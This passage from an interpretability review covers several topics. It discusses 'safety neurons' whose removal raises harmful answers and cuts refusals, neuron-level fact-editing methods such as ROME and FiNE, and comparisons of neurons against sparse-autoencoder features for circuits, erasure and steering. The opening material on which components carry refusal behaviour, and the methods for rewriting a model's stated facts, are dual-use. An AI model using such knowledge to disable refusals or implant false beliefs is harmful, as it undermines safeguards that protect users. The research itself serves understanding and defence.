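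The two experiments also test different things. Removing a part tests whether a safe model depends on it, while copying activations into a less safe model tests whether they are enough to make that model safer. Both results could be right if early attention modules help recognise a dangerous request and later neurons help shape the reply, though neither study tested this. Removing the safety neurons barely affected answers to general knowledge questions, and removing a random set of the same size raised harmful answers only from 4% to 6%, so the damage was fairly specific.

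Experiments that switch neurons off can also miss important ones, because other neurons may compensate for them. To find these backup neurons, Li and colleagues searched three times, holding the neurons they had already found at their average activation on harmless requests. They also applied the same patching to 300 control neurons that the search had not selected, to measure how much refusals vary. This tests individual neurons more carefully than the other studies do, but some of the "neurons" are coordinates of a module's output, which has no privileged basis.

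Their 88 neurons matter for refusing dangerous text, but they don't account for all refusals. On a separate test, the ten models refused between 79% and nearly 100% of harmful text requests, so a drop of 9 to 33 points probably leaves many refusals in place. For images, the same search found between zero and nine neurons per model, even though images do affect refusals. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 2% of harmless requests on their own and 25% when a harmful image came with them. A search for individual neurons can therefore find almost nothing even when the behaviour is measurable.

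Zhao and colleagues found that the safety neurons for any two languages usually overlapped by less than 30%, while *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports a small shared set that regulates safety across languages. These findings are compatible, but they are another reason not to treat a model's safety neurons as one fixed list.

### Editing facts

Researchers have also intervened on neurons to change what a model states as fact. "Locate-then-edit" methods search for the part of a model that supplies a fact, then change its weights so the model gives a new answer. ROME, the best-known example, searches by causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and edits a feed-forward block.

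If the search finds where a fact is stored, it should also show where to edit. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that causal tracing is of little help in choosing which layer to edit. Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, showed that the methods used to edit facts can also change a model's grammar. They argue that feed-forward weights hold complex patterns that do not amount to knowledge.

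*Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan et al., 2025), on which Wang is second author, responds to the first problem with a finer search. It argues that ROME relies too much on the subject of a fact and too little on the relation. For example, if an edit changes a model's answer for the next Olympic host city from Tokyo to Los Angeles, the model may also answer "Los Angeles" to other questions about the Olympics.

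Their method, FiNE, gives each neuron a contribution score for a word t of the answer:

cᵢ = aᵢ (vᵢ · uₜ)

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation at the end of the prompt, vᵢ is its row of V, and uₜ is the vector the model uses to score word t as the next word. If the activation is 2 and the dot product is 0.3, the neuron adds 0.6 to the score of "Tokyo". This measures only the neuron's direct effect on the word's score, while Dai and colleagues' attribution score also includes its effects through later layers.

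FiNE selects the highest-scoring neurons, leaving out the last few layers to protect the model's fluency. It then learns a vector to add to each selected neuron's row of V. The training rewards the new answer and penalises needless repetition of it and changes to the model's other predictions.

Pan and colleagues compared methods on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. In the table, "success" is the percentage of edits that produce the new answer. "Locality" is the percentage of answers that stay the same when the question asks about a different relation. "Consequences" is accuracy on questions whose answers follow from the new fact. Lower fluency means more repetitive text.

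| Method | Success | Locality | Consequences | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.5 | – | 14.8 | 612.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 18.1 | 80.2 | 10.8 | 580.0 |
| ROME | 99.2 | 37.4 | 16.1 | 600.0 |
| FiNE | 99.8 | 84.2 | 17.5 | 545.7 |
| New fact in the prompt | 100.0 | 60.6 | 59.0 | – |

FiNE succeeds as often as ROME and disturbs far fewer other facts, though models edited with it produce more repetitive text. The comparison makes a good practical case for editing neurons instead of a whole block. The knowledge-neuron method's high locality means little, because the edited model gave the new answer only 18.1% of the time, less often than the unedited model.

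FiNE's success at editing is weaker evidence about where the model stores its facts. FiNE trains the selected rows until the answer changes, so success shows that those rows can control the answer. Suppose earlier layers retrieve the fact that Tokyo is the host, and a later neuron only helps output the word "Tokyo". Retraining that neuron to promote "Los Angeles" would change the answer but leave the stored fact intact. FiNE is especially open to this problem because its score is higher for neurons that directly promote the answer word.

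The results on logical consequences also suggest that the edit did not replace the model's only record of the fact. If it had, conclusions that depend on the fact should have changed too, but FiNE raised accuracy on those questions only from 14.8% to 17.5%. GPT-J can answer many more of them, since it got 59% right when the new fact was in its prompt.

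## Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features compared directly

### The case for features

The studies of skills, safety and fact editing took the neuron as their unit from the start. To find out whether neurons are a better unit than SAE features, researchers have to run the same test on both.

Early comparisons measured how easy the units are to describe. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had a language model describe each unit and then predict its activations from the description. They scored each unit's interpretability by how well the predictions matched its real activations. SAE features scored far above the model's own coordinates in early layers but barely above them in the last layer. However, most of these coordinates came from the vector passed between layers, which has no privileged basis, so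 they were not neurons in Wang's sense. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted features from a layer of 512 neurons and concluded that features are better units than neurons.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared neurons and SAE features on stored facts. They used Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, a public collection of SAEs, and factual sentences like those Dai and colleagues had used. They picked the features most active on each fact, and picked knowledge neurons with a method from their earlier work. The figures below are approximate.

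| Measure | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the right answer's probability when all chosen units are removed | 85% | 45% |
| Fall when only the top unit is removed | 60% | 20% |
| Average interpretability score | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Erased facts the model no longer gives | 80% | 65% |
| The same, with reworded questions | 70% | 25% |
| Unrelated questions still answered correctly | 70% | 20% |

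The last three rows come from an erasure test in which Chen, Cao and colleagues trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, and then tried to remove them. The neuron method set each chosen neuron's whole row of V to zero. Their own method, FeatureEdit, used the SAE to find the neurons a feature depends on and set only selected weights to zero. Both methods therefore edit neuron weights, and FeatureEdit uses the SAE only to help choose which ones.

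They also tested whether the units respond to one kind of fact. They took the units linked to five relations, such as a person's employer, and varied the share of facts about those relations in a set of 2,591 facts. The features were almost inactive when the share was zero and became more active as it rose. The neurons were active even at zero, and their activity changed little between 60% and 100%. Part of this difference may arise because the features were chosen for being active on those same facts.

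The probability figures have a more serious problem. To remove a feature, Chen, Cao and colleagues set it to zero in the SAE, rebuilt the activations from the remaining features, and put the result back into the model. But an SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, warn that this kind of replacement mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the SAE's error. If h is the original vector, z the SAE's units before the edit and z′ the units after it, the two ways of making the edit are:

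replacing the vector: h′ = Dz′ + g

keeping the error: h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Removing a feature through an SAE's reconstruction introduces reconstruction error, which switching off a neuron does not. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.60, and substituting the SAE's unedited reconstruction lowers it to 0.48. If removing the feature then lowers it to 0.09, the total fall is 85%, but reconstruction error accounts for nearly a quarter of that fall.

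The location of the features explains less of the gap. The 85% figure is for features of the vector that leaves the feed-forward block, which also carries information from earlier layers. Features from inside the block had an effect about a tenth smaller, but still much larger than that of neurons. The erasure result is harder to generalise because deleting a whole row is a cruder edit than the one FiNE makes.

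Features have a large advantage over neurons on interpretability scores, which don't depend on removing anything. Even the most active neurons scored below 0.4 when tested one at a time, compared with about 0.7 for the most active features. But a high score doesn't prove that a unit reflects something the model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe experiments in which SAEs trained on models with random weights got similar average scores in several settings.

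### The case for neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons tested neurons unfairly. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They paired each example with one that changed the subject's number, as in "The parent". For each of four sentence patterns, they found circuits using 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others.

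They scored a circuit by m, the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, in four conditions. In m(model), everything runs normally. In m(circuit), only the circuit's units run normally, and every other unit of the same kind is fixed at its average activation. In m(rest), the circuit's units are fixed and the others run normally. In m(none), all of these units are fixed.

Faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(none)] / [m(model) − m(none)]

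Completeness = [m(rest) − m(none)] / [m(model) − m(none)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it produces the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model cannot. If the metric is 5.0 for the full model, 4.8 with only the circuit, 1.2 with only the rest of the model and 1.0 with neither, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

Two changes closed the gap between neurons and SAE features. The larger one was to measure activations before the down-projection (the multiplication by V). Earlier circuit studies had used as their baseline the coordinates of the block's output, after that multiplication, which have no privileged basis. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

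The other change was a better way to choose the units. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, the approach behind Dai and colleagues' attribution score, but the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. They then used RelP, which treats each nonlinear operation as if it were linear around the current input. RelP scores each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the paired sentences by a single gradient. They used the linear approximation only to select neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model.

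With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model that has about 459,000. The 200 may include the same neuron more than once, because each neuron was counted separately at each position in the sentence. Attention kept running throughout, so these neurons don't do the whole task alone. Tests on two Gemma-2 models supported the same conclusion.

Wang studies these neurons, so the result removes one objection to his choice of unit by showing that, on this task, explanations using neurons need not be longer than explanations using features. It doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because the test sentences only involve agreement.

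Arora and colleagues come closer to a claim about meaning in a study of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they found 257 influential neurons and sorted the 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 questions, rescaling one neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. A single neuron can therefore have a large and understandable effect. But they chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so those neurons provide little evidence about the other 234.

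### Whether the same neurons recur

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still poorly describe how the model does the task, if different examples use different neurons or if the same neurons matter for every task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested both possibilities in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the neurons selected in at least half of the examples.

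Neuron circuits were specific to their task. Deleting a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than deleting another task's circuit, depending on the attribution method. For circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the difference was only 1 to 5 points. The neuron result fits the task comparisons of Wang and colleagues. The one clear exception was a task about who receives an object in a story, where deleting the task's own neuron circuit had no effect.

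The circuits were much less consistent. In the median case, only about 4% of the neurons on an example's list belonged to the task's circuit, compared with about 80% to 90% for heads and blocks. The two attribution methods also selected mostly different neurons for the same task, with only 16% of all selected neurons common to both.

The low consistency is weaker evidence against small neuron circuits than it looks. In these models, 10% of the neurons is at least 22,900, over 100 times as many as Arora and colleagues needed for agreement, and many of them probably contribute almost nothing. Even the smallest lists Li and Subramani tried, at 1%, had more than 2,000 neurons. It is still unknown whether the 200 most important neurons recur from one example to the next. Neurons are also more likely to recur across agreement sentences built from a few templates than across varied science questions.

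In Gemma-2-2B, using SAE features instead of neurons did not solve the problem. Feature circuits were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits and about as specific, with a specificity gap of 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons.

### Limits of SAE features

SAEs' imperfect reconstruction also matters for circuits. In the agreement test, Arora and colleagues allowed SAE circuits to include the reconstruction error as an extra unit. This unit can help a circuit reproduce the behaviour, but nobody can say what it means.

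SAEs also tend to split features into finer ones. Cunningham and colleagues found one feature for apostrophes that mostly predicted a following "s", another for words like "I'll", and a third for words like "don't". These splits may reflect real distinctions in the model, but they make it hard to say which unit represents a concept.

A related problem is absorption, in which a unit for a general property doesn't activate on some examples because a more specialised unit already covers them. For example, a unit for Texan cities might not respond to "Dallas" if another unit responds specifically to Dallas. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that an inactive unit therefore doesn't show that the information is absent. This weakens the hope that features could provide a complete list of what a model represents, since an inactive "deception" unit would not rule out deception.

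SAEs have also done poorly in practical tests against simpler methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods could detect 500 concepts in text and steer two Gemma-2 models towards them. One simple method, difference in means, averages the model's internal vectors over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't. Guessing would score 0.5 in the detection column. Steering scores range from 0 to 2, with higher scores for answers that include the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently.

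| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE unit chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE unit chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Much of the SAEs' weakness in detection came from poor descriptions, since using labelled examples to choose the unit raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Choosing units this way did not improve steering. The detection test was fairly easy, as a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

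Wu and colleagues did not test neurons, so their results don't favour Wang's use of single neurons as the unit of interpretation. The difference in means is a direction across many coordinates, so its success fits the view that models represent concepts as directions. It counts only against the idea that SAEs are the best way to find those directions.

In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend different methods for different tasks. They favour an ordinary trained classifier for detecting a known property, and a direction computed directly from the activations for controlling a model's output. For testing a precise hypothesis about where a computation happens, they suggest that neurons or attention heads may be the right unit. They see the strongest case for SAEs in exploration, when researchers don't yet know what to look for and want one set of features for many questions.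 This seems a fair reading of the comparisons above, in which features are easier to describe and neurons are at least as good for tracing the one well-tested behaviour.

### Wang's own work with SAEs

In February 2025, Wang announced OpenSAE, an SAE toolkit he helped release. The same month, he announced that a conference had accepted the paper on FiNE, a method that edits individual neurons.

He is also fifth of seven authors on *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a study that uses OpenSAE. The team searched all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B for units that track 145 linguistic features, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each feature, they wrote 50 sentences that contain it and 50 minimally changed versions that don't. For politeness, one could pair "Would you please sit down" with "Please sit down".

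They scored each SAE unit on the probability that adding the feature switches the unit on if it was off, and the probability that removing the feature switches it off if it was on. The score is the harmonic mean, so both probabilities must be high for a unit to score well. A unit with 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.45, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 0.6. The units they selected averaged between 0.64 and 0.86, depending on the language and the type of feature.

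Their main finding is that different layers roughly specialise in different aspects of language. In 50 English sentences, units for word forms and basic syntax were most prominent in the first three layers. Next came units for complex syntax, then conversational functions such as tag questions, then figurative language such as metaphor in the upper half of the model.

The causal evidence is weaker. Jing and colleagues raised a unit's activation to 10 or set it to 0. The effects were too small for people to see easily, so they asked GPT-4o whether the feature had become more or less prominent in the output. Raising the politeness units worked in 60% of trials, against 32% for random units, and switching them off worked in 44%, against 20%. But switching off the simile units worked less often than switching off random ones (48% against 52%). Jing and colleagues suggest that other units may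 compensate for those switched off, as backup neurons can.

*LinguaLens* contains the clearest statement on polysemanticity in any paper Wang co-authored. Jing and colleagues write that even neurons, "the finest native components", respond to multiple conditions, and that researchers therefore need finer-grained structures. This is the standard argument for SAEs, though Wang, as fifth author, may have had little to do with the wording. Jing and colleagues cite polysemanticity as a known problem and don't measure it. They also don't run their tests on neurons, so the study can't show that SAE units did better than neurons.

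Wang also kept working on neurons, and in the same year he co-led the follow-up that found an arithmetic shortcut through a skill neuron in Qwen 1.5. His publications suggest that he chooses the unit to suit the question, using neurons to locate and edit behaviour and SAEs to catalogue what a model represents.
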